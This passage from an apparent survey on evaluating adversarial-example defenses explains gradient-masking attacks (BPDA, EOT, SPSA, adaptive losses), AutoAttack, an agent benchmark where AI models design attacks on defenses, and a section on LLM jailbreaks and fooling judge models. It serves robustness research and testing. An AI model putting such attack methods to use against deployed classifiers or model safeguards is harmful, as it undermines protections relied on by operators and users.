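where E is the average over t. The attacker can therefore draw a few transformations at each step, compute a gradient for each, and move in the direction of their average. Xie and colleagues had attacked a small fixed set of patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". But EOT doesn't need to go through every pattern, because fresh samples at each step are enough to estimate the average. With EOT, accuracy fell to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

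Guo and colleagues combined randomness with steps that have no derivative. One of their defenses deletes random pixels and fills them in again, and another rebuilds the image from small patches of clean images. Their strongest defenses kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet. Athalye and colleagues used EOT and BPDA together and reduced the accuracy of the strongest to 0%.

The third randomized defense was stochastic activation pruning, which Dhillon and colleagues introduced in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018). It randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero, most often the small ones, and scales up the rest to compensate. Dhillon and colleagues tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by averaging ten gradients at each step, and reported that its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

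That result rested on a mistake. The original defense averages its answer over many passes through the network, but Carlini left out the averaging when he re-implemented the defense. To keep clean accuracy at about 83%, he then had to prune fewer values than the defense prescribes, which weakened it. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) reported in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the 2018 attack does not work on the correct version. Even after more than 10,000 steps, the attack produced the intended label for fewer than half of the images.

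They then noticed that adversarial examples built on the network without pruning succeeded more often, 70% of the time. This led to an attack that keeps the pruning on the forward pass but leaves it out on the backward pass, as in BPDA, and that attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. So the defense does fail, though the first demonstration was wrong. Dhillon and Carlini could find the error only because both groups had published their code. They also warn that BPDA follows an incorrect gradient, and that using it carelessly often makes an attack weaker.

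### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Another group of defenses runs a long computation on the image, in a loop, before classifying it. To compute a gradient through the loop, software treats it as a very deep network and multiplies the gradient by a new factor for every pass. Over a hundred passes, factors of 0.5 shrink the gradient by about 10³⁰ and factors of 1.5 enlarge it by about 10¹⁷, which makes it useless to an attacker in either case.

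PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses a generative model to move each image toward a more probable one nearby, to try to remove the attacker's changes. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary classifier protected this way, and thought vanishing gradients made it impractical to attack the whole system. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid computing gradients through the image-cleaning step, and accuracy fell to 9%.

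They also proposed a second remedy, reparameterization. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the preprocessing step g leaves alone:

x = h(z), with g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

Since g does nothing to such images, the attacker can drop it and search over z, using the gradient of f(h(z)). This suits defenses like *Defense-GAN* (2018), by Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa. Their defense trains a generator G, which turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. To classify an image, it searches for the z whose picture is closest and classifies that picture instead. Athalye and colleagues minimized

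‖G(z) − x‖² + c × ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is low when the classifier is wrong and c sets how much this counts relative to staying close to the original image x. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures for every image, with an average change of 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these pictures as they are and misclassify them.

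The real Defense-GAN's search is imprecise and returns a slightly different picture, which often no longer fools the classifier. Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA against the real system, and lowered its accuracy only to 55%. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues reported a stronger attack in the 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017). They searched over z as before, but added random offsets to the picture during the attack so that it would still work after an imprecise search. This lowered accuracy from the claimed 96% to 3%, or to 5% with the settings that Defense-GAN's developers recommended.

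### The ICLR 2018 case study

Nine defenses at the conference claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues considered six of these seven completely broken and the other, Defense-GAN, partly broken.

| Defense | Data | Obfuscated gradients | Accuracy under attack | Tested without the adversarial training its developers had combined with it |
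|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% | Yes |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered | 0% | Yes |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% | No |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% | No |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% | Yes |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 9% | Yes |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing | 55% | No |
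| PGD adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | None | 47% | No |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 15% | No |

The perturbation limit was ℓ∞ = 0.031 in most rows. Input transformations and Defense-GAN had ℓ2 limits, and cascade adversarial training had an ℓ∞ limit of 0.015. Figures for different datasets are not comparable, because ImageNet is much harder than CIFAR-10 and MNIST is much easier.

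Four of the tested defenses had been proposed in combination with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues attacked them without it to see what each new idea contributed, and reported combined results for two of the four. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 80%, which their attack reduced to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone. They attributed this to the weak attack that Buckman and colleagues had used during training, which did not make the network robust to stronger ones. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

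Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an image's distances to its neighbors are distributed. Ma and colleagues used it to detect adversarial examples but did not offer it as a defense. Their own attempt to evade the detector never succeeded, because the gradient doesn't account for the set of nearest neighbors changing as the image changes. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and built adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

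Cascade adversarial training, by Na and colleagues, trains a network partly on adversarial examples built earlier for another network. It doesn't hide gradients. Na and colleagues tested it with a strong attack and reported only 16% accuracy, so there was little to refute. PGD training keeps over 70% accuracy at the same perturbation limit.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest an attack is failing. None of them could occur if the attack found the worst permitted change to the input.

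- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack could take the same single step and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a low peak of the loss.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can. Buckman and colleagues had measured 80% accuracy under their white-box attack on thermometer encoding with adversarial training, but only 67% on adversarial examples built for another network.
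- **An attack with no limit on the change does not always succeed.** Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. Samangouei and colleagues' own unlimited attack on Defense-GAN fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.** Random changes do far less harm than changes that follow the gradient. If 100,000 random tries succeed where the gradient attack failed, the gradient was pointing the wrong way.
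- **A larger limit does not raise the success rate.** Every change permitted under a small limit is also permitted under a larger one, so the attack should never do worse and should soon do much better.

Carlini and colleagues made the test with unlimited perturbations more specific. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 can turn any image into the same solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. They also recommend doubling the number of attack steps to see whether accuracy falls further, and testing a randomized defense with its randomness fixed at one value. If the attack still fails with the randomness fixed, something else is stopping it.

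These checks can reveal a bad attack, but passing them proves little about whether a defense works. Carlini and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defenses would pass their whole checklist. Developers now often run such checks on their own work, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) does for a new network component. But *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020), which broke thirteen later defenses, concluded that an attack must always be carefully tuned to the defense, and that nobody can automate this tuning.

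Gradient masking still happens by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-mark classifiers so confident that their gradients came out as zero in limited-precision arithmetic, much as in defensive distillation. For one network, the attack success rate did not rise steadily with the perturbation limit, which is a warning sign of masking. A modified loss function solved the problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, counts gradient masking as an open problem because no single procedure detects it in every type of system. It mentions wrong gradients in defenses that clean images with diffusion models as a recent example.

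### Attacks that need no gradient

If a defense may be hiding its gradients, an obvious test is an attack that doesn't use them. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, adapted a method from 1992 called SPSA. It estimates the slope of a function F from the outputs alone. At each step, the attacker draws a vector v that contains +1 or −1 at random for every pixel value, classifies the image with a small multiple δ of v added and again with it subtracted, and computes

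estimate = v × ( F(x + δv) − F(x − δv) ) / (2δ)

The attacker averages many such estimates, takes a step and clips the result as in PGD.

This works on the rounding example because δ is large enough to cross from one tenth to the next. With δ = 0.05 and v = (1, 1), the two images score 0.3 and 0.4, and the estimate is (−1, −1). With v = (1, −1), they score 0.6 and 0.1, and the estimate is (5, −5). The average is (2, −3), which happens to be the gradient that BPDA gave.

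Uesato and colleagues tested five defenses, with perturbation limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. They used SPSA where ordinary gradients were unavailable or useless.

| Defense | Data | Accuracy in the original type of test | Accuracy under a stronger attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
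| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | 1% | Averaged gradients |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | PGD |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 47% | None better than PGD |

They called the gap between a defense's measured and true robustness its "obscurity" to the attack. For PixelDefend, the gap is at least 65 points. Athalye and colleagues had already reduced its accuracy to almost the same level, 9%, using BPDA. Because the two attacks are so different, their agreement makes an error in either less likely.

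The denoiser is a neural network that cleans an image before a second network classifies it. It had won a competition in which it faced over 100 attacks designed without knowledge of how it worked. Its developers had tested it only with adversarial examples built for the classifier alone. But every part of the denoiser is differentiable, so gradients were available through both networks. Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on the two networks together and reduced accuracy to zero.

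The adversarially trained network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. A model without masking should behave this way, and the result supports the view of Mądry and colleagues that PGD comes close to the worst case. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applied the same comparison to kernel methods, an older family of classifiers, and found signs of masking in only one model, which used a Laplace kernel.

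SPSA, a gradient-free attack, needs orders of magnitude more computation than PGD. Carlini and colleagues found that gradient-free attacks do badly against randomized defenses, because the noise in the output hides the small differences these attacks depend on.

### Adversarial logit pairing

A defense can also stall attacks without any rounding, randomness or long loops. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a term to the training loss that pulls the logits for a clean image x and its adversarial version x′ together:

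loss = adversarial training loss + λ × average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

Here f(x) stands for the logits and λ sets the strength of the term. They reported that this raised ImageNet accuracy under targeted white-box attacks from 3.9% to 27.9%, with the change to each pixel value limited to 16/255. Their attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255. Moving a pixel value from its original to the limit takes at least eight such steps, which leaves at most two for changing direction.

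Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the released attack code on the released model but raised the number of steps from 20 to 100, and accuracy fell sharply. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its target label on 98.6% of images. The loss surface around the images was bumpier than for an ordinary network, so PGD needed more steps but still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but replied that the figures in their paper came from other models, which they had not released.

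Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that the method departs from the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues. It trains partly on clean images, and its training attack targets a particular wrong label instead of maximizing the loss.

Kannan and colleagues also proposed two variants that don't need adversarial examples during training. Clean logit pairing pulls together the logits of two unrelated images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. To their surprise, both variants made networks look very robust on MNIST. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained such networks and attacked them with a perturbation limit of 0.3.

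| MNIST network | PGD, 40 small steps | PGD, 200 large steps | The same with 10,000 restarts | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 44.8% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 54.1% |
| PGD adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 92.9% |

Against clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, the gradient-free attack SPSA, run from a single start, failed on roughly half of the images for which PGD succeeded with many restarts. The gradients in these networks are correct, but the loss has many separate peaks, and an attack that climbs the nearest one can fail with or without gradients. If SPSA had been the only test, logit squeezing would have appeared to have a robust accuracy of 54%.

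Adversarial logit pairing performed better than its two variants. In most of Mosbach and colleagues' comparisons, adversarial training did slightly better with it than without it, even under their strongest attack. On MNIST, the gain was 1.7 points when half of the training images were adversarial, but pairing lowered accuracy by 2.3 points when all of them were. On Tiny ImageNet, adding it to full adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the small gains came from real robustness or only from a loss surface that was harder for attacks to climb.

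## Attacks designed for one defense

After the failures of 2018, researchers began to test their proposed defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the share of new defenses tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defenses and got around every one.

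All thirteen defenses had passed peer review at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. Tramèr and colleagues chose each one to illustrate a different idea, so the sample can't show how often defenses fail in general. But they reported on every defense they initially selected, including one they expected to withstand attack, and the developers of twelve of the thirteen confirmed the results.

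None of these attacks needed a new technique. The original tests had failed because of how the developers combined known techniques. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Three of the thirteen had no explicit adaptive test, so "nearly all" slightly overstates how many did.

The table lists the defenses with comparable before-and-after figures on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limit was about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01.

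| Defense | What it does | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Max-Mahalanobis center loss | Trains toward a fixed target point for each class | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks trained on different yes-or-no tasks | 57% | under 5% |
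| Ensemble diversity | Combines networks trained to differ in their wrong answers | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, separate classifier | Checks the label with a detector for that class | 30% | 11% |
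| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors only | Picks the class whose detector scores highest | 55% | 37% |

Mixup inference kept the highest accuracy, but only because it was applied to a network that was already robust. That network had 42.5% accuracy without mixup inference, so the defense added almost nothing.

### What the original tests got wrong

An attack should normally go through the whole defense. Mixup inference blends the input with several other images, at 60% to 40%, and averages the network's logits over all the blends. Its developers attacked it by building several adversarial examples separately and averaging them, which is unlikely to work if each example fails on its own. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran PGD through the blending, so that each step followed a gradient averaged over many blends. Another of the thirteen, a defense for digits, compressed each image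 before classifying it. The compression was already differentiable, and an attack that included it had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

When a defense has many parts, it may be enough to attack one of them. A generative classifier by Li and colleagues combined three networks and summed four terms to score each class. Only one term varied much between classes, and PGD on that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The weak part of the error-correcting codes defense was its implementation, which accidentally made the gradients numerically unstable. It passed each network's output through a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1, took a logarithm, applied a softmax and took another logarithm. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing function and the first logarithm and switched to a more stable loss, accuracy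 fell from 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with five random starts each, reduced it to below 5%.

Verma and Swami, who developed the codes, had reported nearly 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with that limit can turn any image solid gray, so accuracy should have fallen to the level of guessing. Verma and Swami had taken the drop in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking.

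The choice of loss matters even more. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Many of the original tests used a loss without this property, so even a perfect search for its maximum could have failed. For example, a detector by Roth and colleagues adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits then shift too far toward another class. Ordinary PGD makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong answer, so the logits drop sharply once the detector adds noise. Attacks that minimize the change to the image produce examples so close to the boundary between classes that noise pushes them back over it. The detector catches both kinds, and Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255.

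Raising the usual loss further makes the confidence more abnormal and the example easier to detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead minimized the distance between the altered image's logits and those of an ordinary image from another class, while averaging over the noise. Every altered image then fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of them. Roth and colleagues had also averaged over the noise, but this wasn't enough with the usual loss.

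Even a suitable loss needs a thorough search. The developers of ensemble diversity had tested it with many attacks, but three of these were close variants of PGD, which tend to fail together. All three took only ten steps of a tenth of the limit. Tramèr and colleagues changed one setting at a time:

| Change to the attack on ensemble diversity | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
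| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeats of the different attack | 0% |

The different attack starts from an image that is far from the original and already misclassified, then moves toward the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers. Most of the drop in accuracy came from using more and larger steps, which anyone could have tried in an afternoon.

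### k-Winners-Take-All

Most defenses that hide gradients do so by accident, but Xiao and colleagues designed k-Winners-Take-All to do it. Each layer of the network keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1 and a layer produces the values 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0, the next layer receives 3.0, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image then raises the second value to 3.1, the next layer receives 0, 3.1 and 0. Over many layers, small changes to the image make the output jump unpredictably. The gradient reflects only the values that each layer currently keeps, so it gives no information about the next jump.

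Xiao and colleagues reported 13.1% accuracy for a network with this component and 50.0% for one that was also adversarially trained. They ran gradient attacks with 20 to 40 steps and no repeats. They also tried adversarial examples built on a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same design can still differ a lot internally. Even the best attacks of this kind usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of 50% accuracy.

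Even with 400 steps, PGD found adversarial examples only by luck. Tramèr and colleagues then plotted the logits along a random direction from an image. The curve had flat stretches and sudden jumps, even though the plot covered changes to the image of at most 0.1%. Such a curve is like a staircase, where each step is flat but the average slope still shows which way is down. Their final attack took 100 steps, and at each one it estimated the average slope from 20,000 random changes around the image, each roughly as large as the limit. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

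### The modified softmax loss

Pang and colleagues changed the loss used in training. Their network turns an image x into a list of numbers g(x), and each class i has a fixed target point μᵢ in the same space. Training pulls g(x) toward the target point of the correct class by minimizing

½ ‖g(x) − μ_y‖

where y is the correct label. To classify an image, the network returns the class with the nearest target point. The original paper contains a lot of theory about where to place these points, but Tramèr and colleagues didn't need it for their attack.

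Pang and colleagues tested the network with standard attacks, which need logits, so they used the negative distance to each class's target point as its logit and applied softmax. The logit for the nearest class was close to 0, and the others were around −200. A gap that large makes the gradient useless, as in defensive distillation.

Dividing the logits by a constant had defeated defensive distillation, but here it lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues took this small improvement as a sign that the attack was using the wrong loss. They dropped the softmax and minimized

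‖g(x) − μᵢ‖²

for each wrong class i in turn. This is the quantity that decides the label, and its slope with respect to g(x) doesn't vanish when the target is far away. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a limit of 0.031.

Pang and colleagues changed the training loss but kept an attack that suited the old one. They added nothing to the network to block gradients. If testing had stopped after the first repair to the attack, the defense's measured accuracy under attack would have been 18%, when its actual accuracy was almost zero.

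### Weak attacks in training

Developers often combine a new defense with adversarial training and report that the two work better together. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

The defense ME-Net deletes each pixel of an image with a fixed probability, then fills in the gaps with matrix completion, a method for estimating the missing entries in a table of numbers. Yang and colleagues trained a network on these rebuilt images. They attacked it with BPDA, a standard attack, treating the rebuilding step as if it returned the image unchanged. They also designed two adaptive attacks, but both did worse than BPDA, so neither was well suited to the defense.

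The standard attack used to evaluate ME-Net computed each gradient with a single random set of deleted pixels. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 40 random sets at every step, a method called expectation over transformation. This reduced ME-Net's accuracy from 35% to 15% without adversarial training and from 50% to 32% with it. The same network architecture keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone.

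The likely cause is the attack used during training. In the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, the network learns only from the altered images that the inner attack finds. Yang and colleagues trained with the same unaveraged attack they later used for testing, so the network learned to resist changes that were far from the worst case. Any component that makes gradients unreliable for an outside attacker also makes them unreliable for the training attack, so adding one can leave the network less robust than adversarial training alone would.

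A stronger training attack might fix this, but averaging over 40 random sets would make each attack step about 40 times slower. Yang and colleagues also had a version of ME-Net with a better rebuilding method, but it was so slow that adversarial training would have taken around ten years of processor time. Tramèr and colleagues tested this version only without adversarial training, and their attack reduced its accuracy to 13%.

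ME-Net's training on incomplete images does seem to give the network a little real robustness. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the deletion and rebuilding steps and attacked the network alone, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, which is unusual for a network with no adversarial training.

In asymmetrical adversarial training, the training attack was incomplete even though nothing hid the gradients. Yin and colleagues trained one detector for each class. Each detector learned to give high scores to images of its own class and low scores to images of other classes, including those an attacker had altered. Tramèr and colleagues found the defense simple and well tested, and at first believed it would resist their attacks.

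The weakness in the original test was again the loss. In the version where the highest-scoring detector decides the label, Yin and colleagues' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct detector gives 3 and the best wrong one gives 1, an attack that adds 4 to both raises this loss from 1 to 5 but leaves the label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised the score of one wrong class relative to all the others until it was the highest. They repeated this for every wrong class, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary PGD training. Doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so 37% is probably close to the true value.

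Tramèr and colleagues traced the shortfall to how the detectors were trained. Each detector was trained on altered images from other classes but never on altered images from its own, so it did not learn to keep its score high when an attacker tried to lower it. They suggested training every detector on altered images of every class but did not test this.

k-Winners-Take-All had the worst result of the three. Its reported 50% looked like an improvement on adversarial training, but the true figure was close to zero. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had failed in the same way in 2018, and networks trained on FGSM examples fail for a related reason.

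### Can a program design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool will ever be able to test defenses comprehensively. As evidence they pointed to AutoAttack, the best automated test at the time. Others had run it on four of the thirteen defenses, and on two of these it only partly succeeded, while the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't run directly on many defenses that detect and reject adversarial examples. They added that for any given attack, someone can build a worthless defense that stops it.

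The general argument holds for an attack fixed in advance, but it doesn't cover a program that reads a defense's code and writes a new attack for it, as a human expert would. Much of the work is already automatic. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that simple algorithms like PGD find adversarial images far more reliably than people could. But people still had to choose the loss and work out how to get a useful gradient.

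In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents, language models that can write and run code and react to the results, could design attacks for specific defenses. They searched 612,495 papers from the past ten years and found 211 distinct defenses with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, often because it needed outdated software. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 exercises from a course on attacking defenses, which contain similar ideas in clean, short code.

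For each defense, the agent gets the code, a working version of the classifier, and 1,000 images. It has to return altered versions of the images within the usual limits, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. It can use any method and any amount of computation. An attack succeeds if it brings accuracy below half of clean accuracy.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works in four stages. It gets the classifier to run on an image, makes the whole defense differentiable, tries a single FGSM step to check that the gradient is useful, and extends this to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 research defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. When part of a defense had no derivative, the agent often couldn't find a substitute. In one case it set the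 gradient to the sum of the pixel values, which doesn't give a useful direction. It never recognized and repaired obfuscated gradients. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of the TensorFlow library.

The conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added newer models.

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Research defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
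| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The gap between the columns suggests that the agents had more trouble with messy code than with the ideas behind the attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defenses.

These percentages are hard to compare with the work of human experts. An attack succeeds only if it cuts a defense's accuracy below half its clean accuracy, which is a strict threshold for a defense that works. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.3% and keeps 44.04% under AutoAttack, just above half, so the strongest known attacks on it would count as failures. The benchmark includes at least one defense based on adversarial training, so even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%. For other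 defenses the threshold is lenient, because an attack can meet it without contradicting what the developers claimed. Some of the defenses have published attacks that may have been in the models' training data. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this raised the early scores, because success rates barely improved even when they gave the model the paper describing the attack.

All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. They still show that software can design some adaptive attacks, for $0.51 to $3.74 per defense in the first version. The 2020 claim was too strong if it meant that every such attack needs a human designer. Its practical advice still holds, because an agent may fail to break a defense for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as an old software library.

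### Harder problems to evaluate

An attack on an image classifier is easy to check, because a program can measure how much each image was changed and count the classifier's wrong answers. In the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers made little progress even under these conditions, and that the field has since moved on to language models, where the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

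Their main example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards. Nobody has a formal definition of "harmful", so researchers usually ask another language model to judge the output. That model makes mistakes, and an attacker may be able to fool it too. The 8/255 limit on changes to an image ensures that a picture of a cat still shows a cat, but jailbreaks have no natural counterpart to it, because harmful text is unacceptable whatever the prompt was. Gradients are less useful because text consists of separate symbols, and human attackers still found better attacks than algorithms did. Companies also update their models without notice, so two groups may be testing different systems under the same name.

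Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images. An image classifier has to recognize guacamole and never label a cat as guacamole, while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Other researchers point out that newer language models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but say that most models still fail against a determined attacker and that weak tests make progress hard to measure.

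The thirteen defenses of 2020 support the concern about testing. Expert reviewers had accepted badly wrong evaluations of them, even though anyone could count the errors. At least one evaluation was off by more than 50 points. The claim that algorithms are poor at finding attacks on language models may not hold for long. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones, mostly without new ideas, though they were compared only with other algorithms, not with human attackers.

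Rando and colleagues want researchers to keep demonstrating attacks on deployed systems, which they consider valuable when the potential harm is clear. For scientific progress, they recommend working on narrow, formally defined problems, as researchers did with small pixel changes in images. They argue that researchers who can't solve those problems have little hope of solving vaguer ones.

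## The standard test and the public leaderboard

Designing a separate attack for every defense takes time and skill, and results from different attacks are hard to compare. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed test that anyone can run without tuning. The paper proposed it as the minimum test for any new defense and did not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the previous ones, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are improved versions of PGD, and the other two, FAB and Square Attack, use different search methods.

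### A step size that adjusts itself

PGD uses a fixed step size, and a bad choice can ruin the attack, as happened in the original tests of adversarial logit pairing and ensemble diversity. Croce and Hein also found that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so a longer run adds little. Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps of twice the perturbation limit, long enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. It shortens the steps when progress slows.

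APGD checks its progress on a fixed schedule, which in a run of 100 steps means after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also does so if the previous check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss found has not increased since then. After halving the step size, it continues from the point with the highest loss so far.

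At a limit of 8/255, for example, the first steps are 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. If only 12 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, the step size drops to 8 and the search resumes from the best point. If every later check also halves it, the last few steps move each pixel value by an eighth of a brightness level. The checks become more frequent as the search goes on, so that the attack can explore the whole permitted region before it converges on a maximum of the loss. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move, which steadies the long early steps. The user chooses only the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

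Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step variants of PGD on 43 defended networks, using cross-entropy, the usual training loss. APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 networks, but the average gain was small. Robust accuracy averaged 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the variant that was most often the strongest. Replacing the loss lowered the average much more, to 48.53%.

### A loss that ignores scale

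Cross-entropy fails when a network's logits are very large, as they were in defensive distillation. For example, a network might give three classes logits of 6, 4 and 1, where the first class is correct. Multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change the prediction, but it lowers the second class's probability from 12% to about 10⁻⁸⁷, and the gradient rounds to zero.

Croce and Hein's replacement is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

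DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the loss is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4. With the larger logits it is −(600 − 400)/(600 − 100), which is also −0.4, so the attack has the same slope in both cases. The loss is zero when the highest wrong-class logit equals the correct one and positive when it is larger. For example, logits of 5 for the correct class and 6 and 1 for the others give a loss of +0.2.

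The numerator is an older loss by Carlini and Wagner. It avoids softmax, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. It did up to 21 points worse than DLR on some networks, and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy and nine times with a targeted DLR loss, each time trying to lift one particular wrong class t above the correct one:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

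The denominator changes because the original one would equal the numerator whenever t has the third-largest logit, which would leave the loss fixed at −1.

The two losses can give very different results. Networks trained with Pang and colleagues' modified softmax loss had gaps of about 200 between their logits, as in the example. On one of these networks, accuracy under APGD was 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.00% with targeted DLR.

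### FAB and Square Attack

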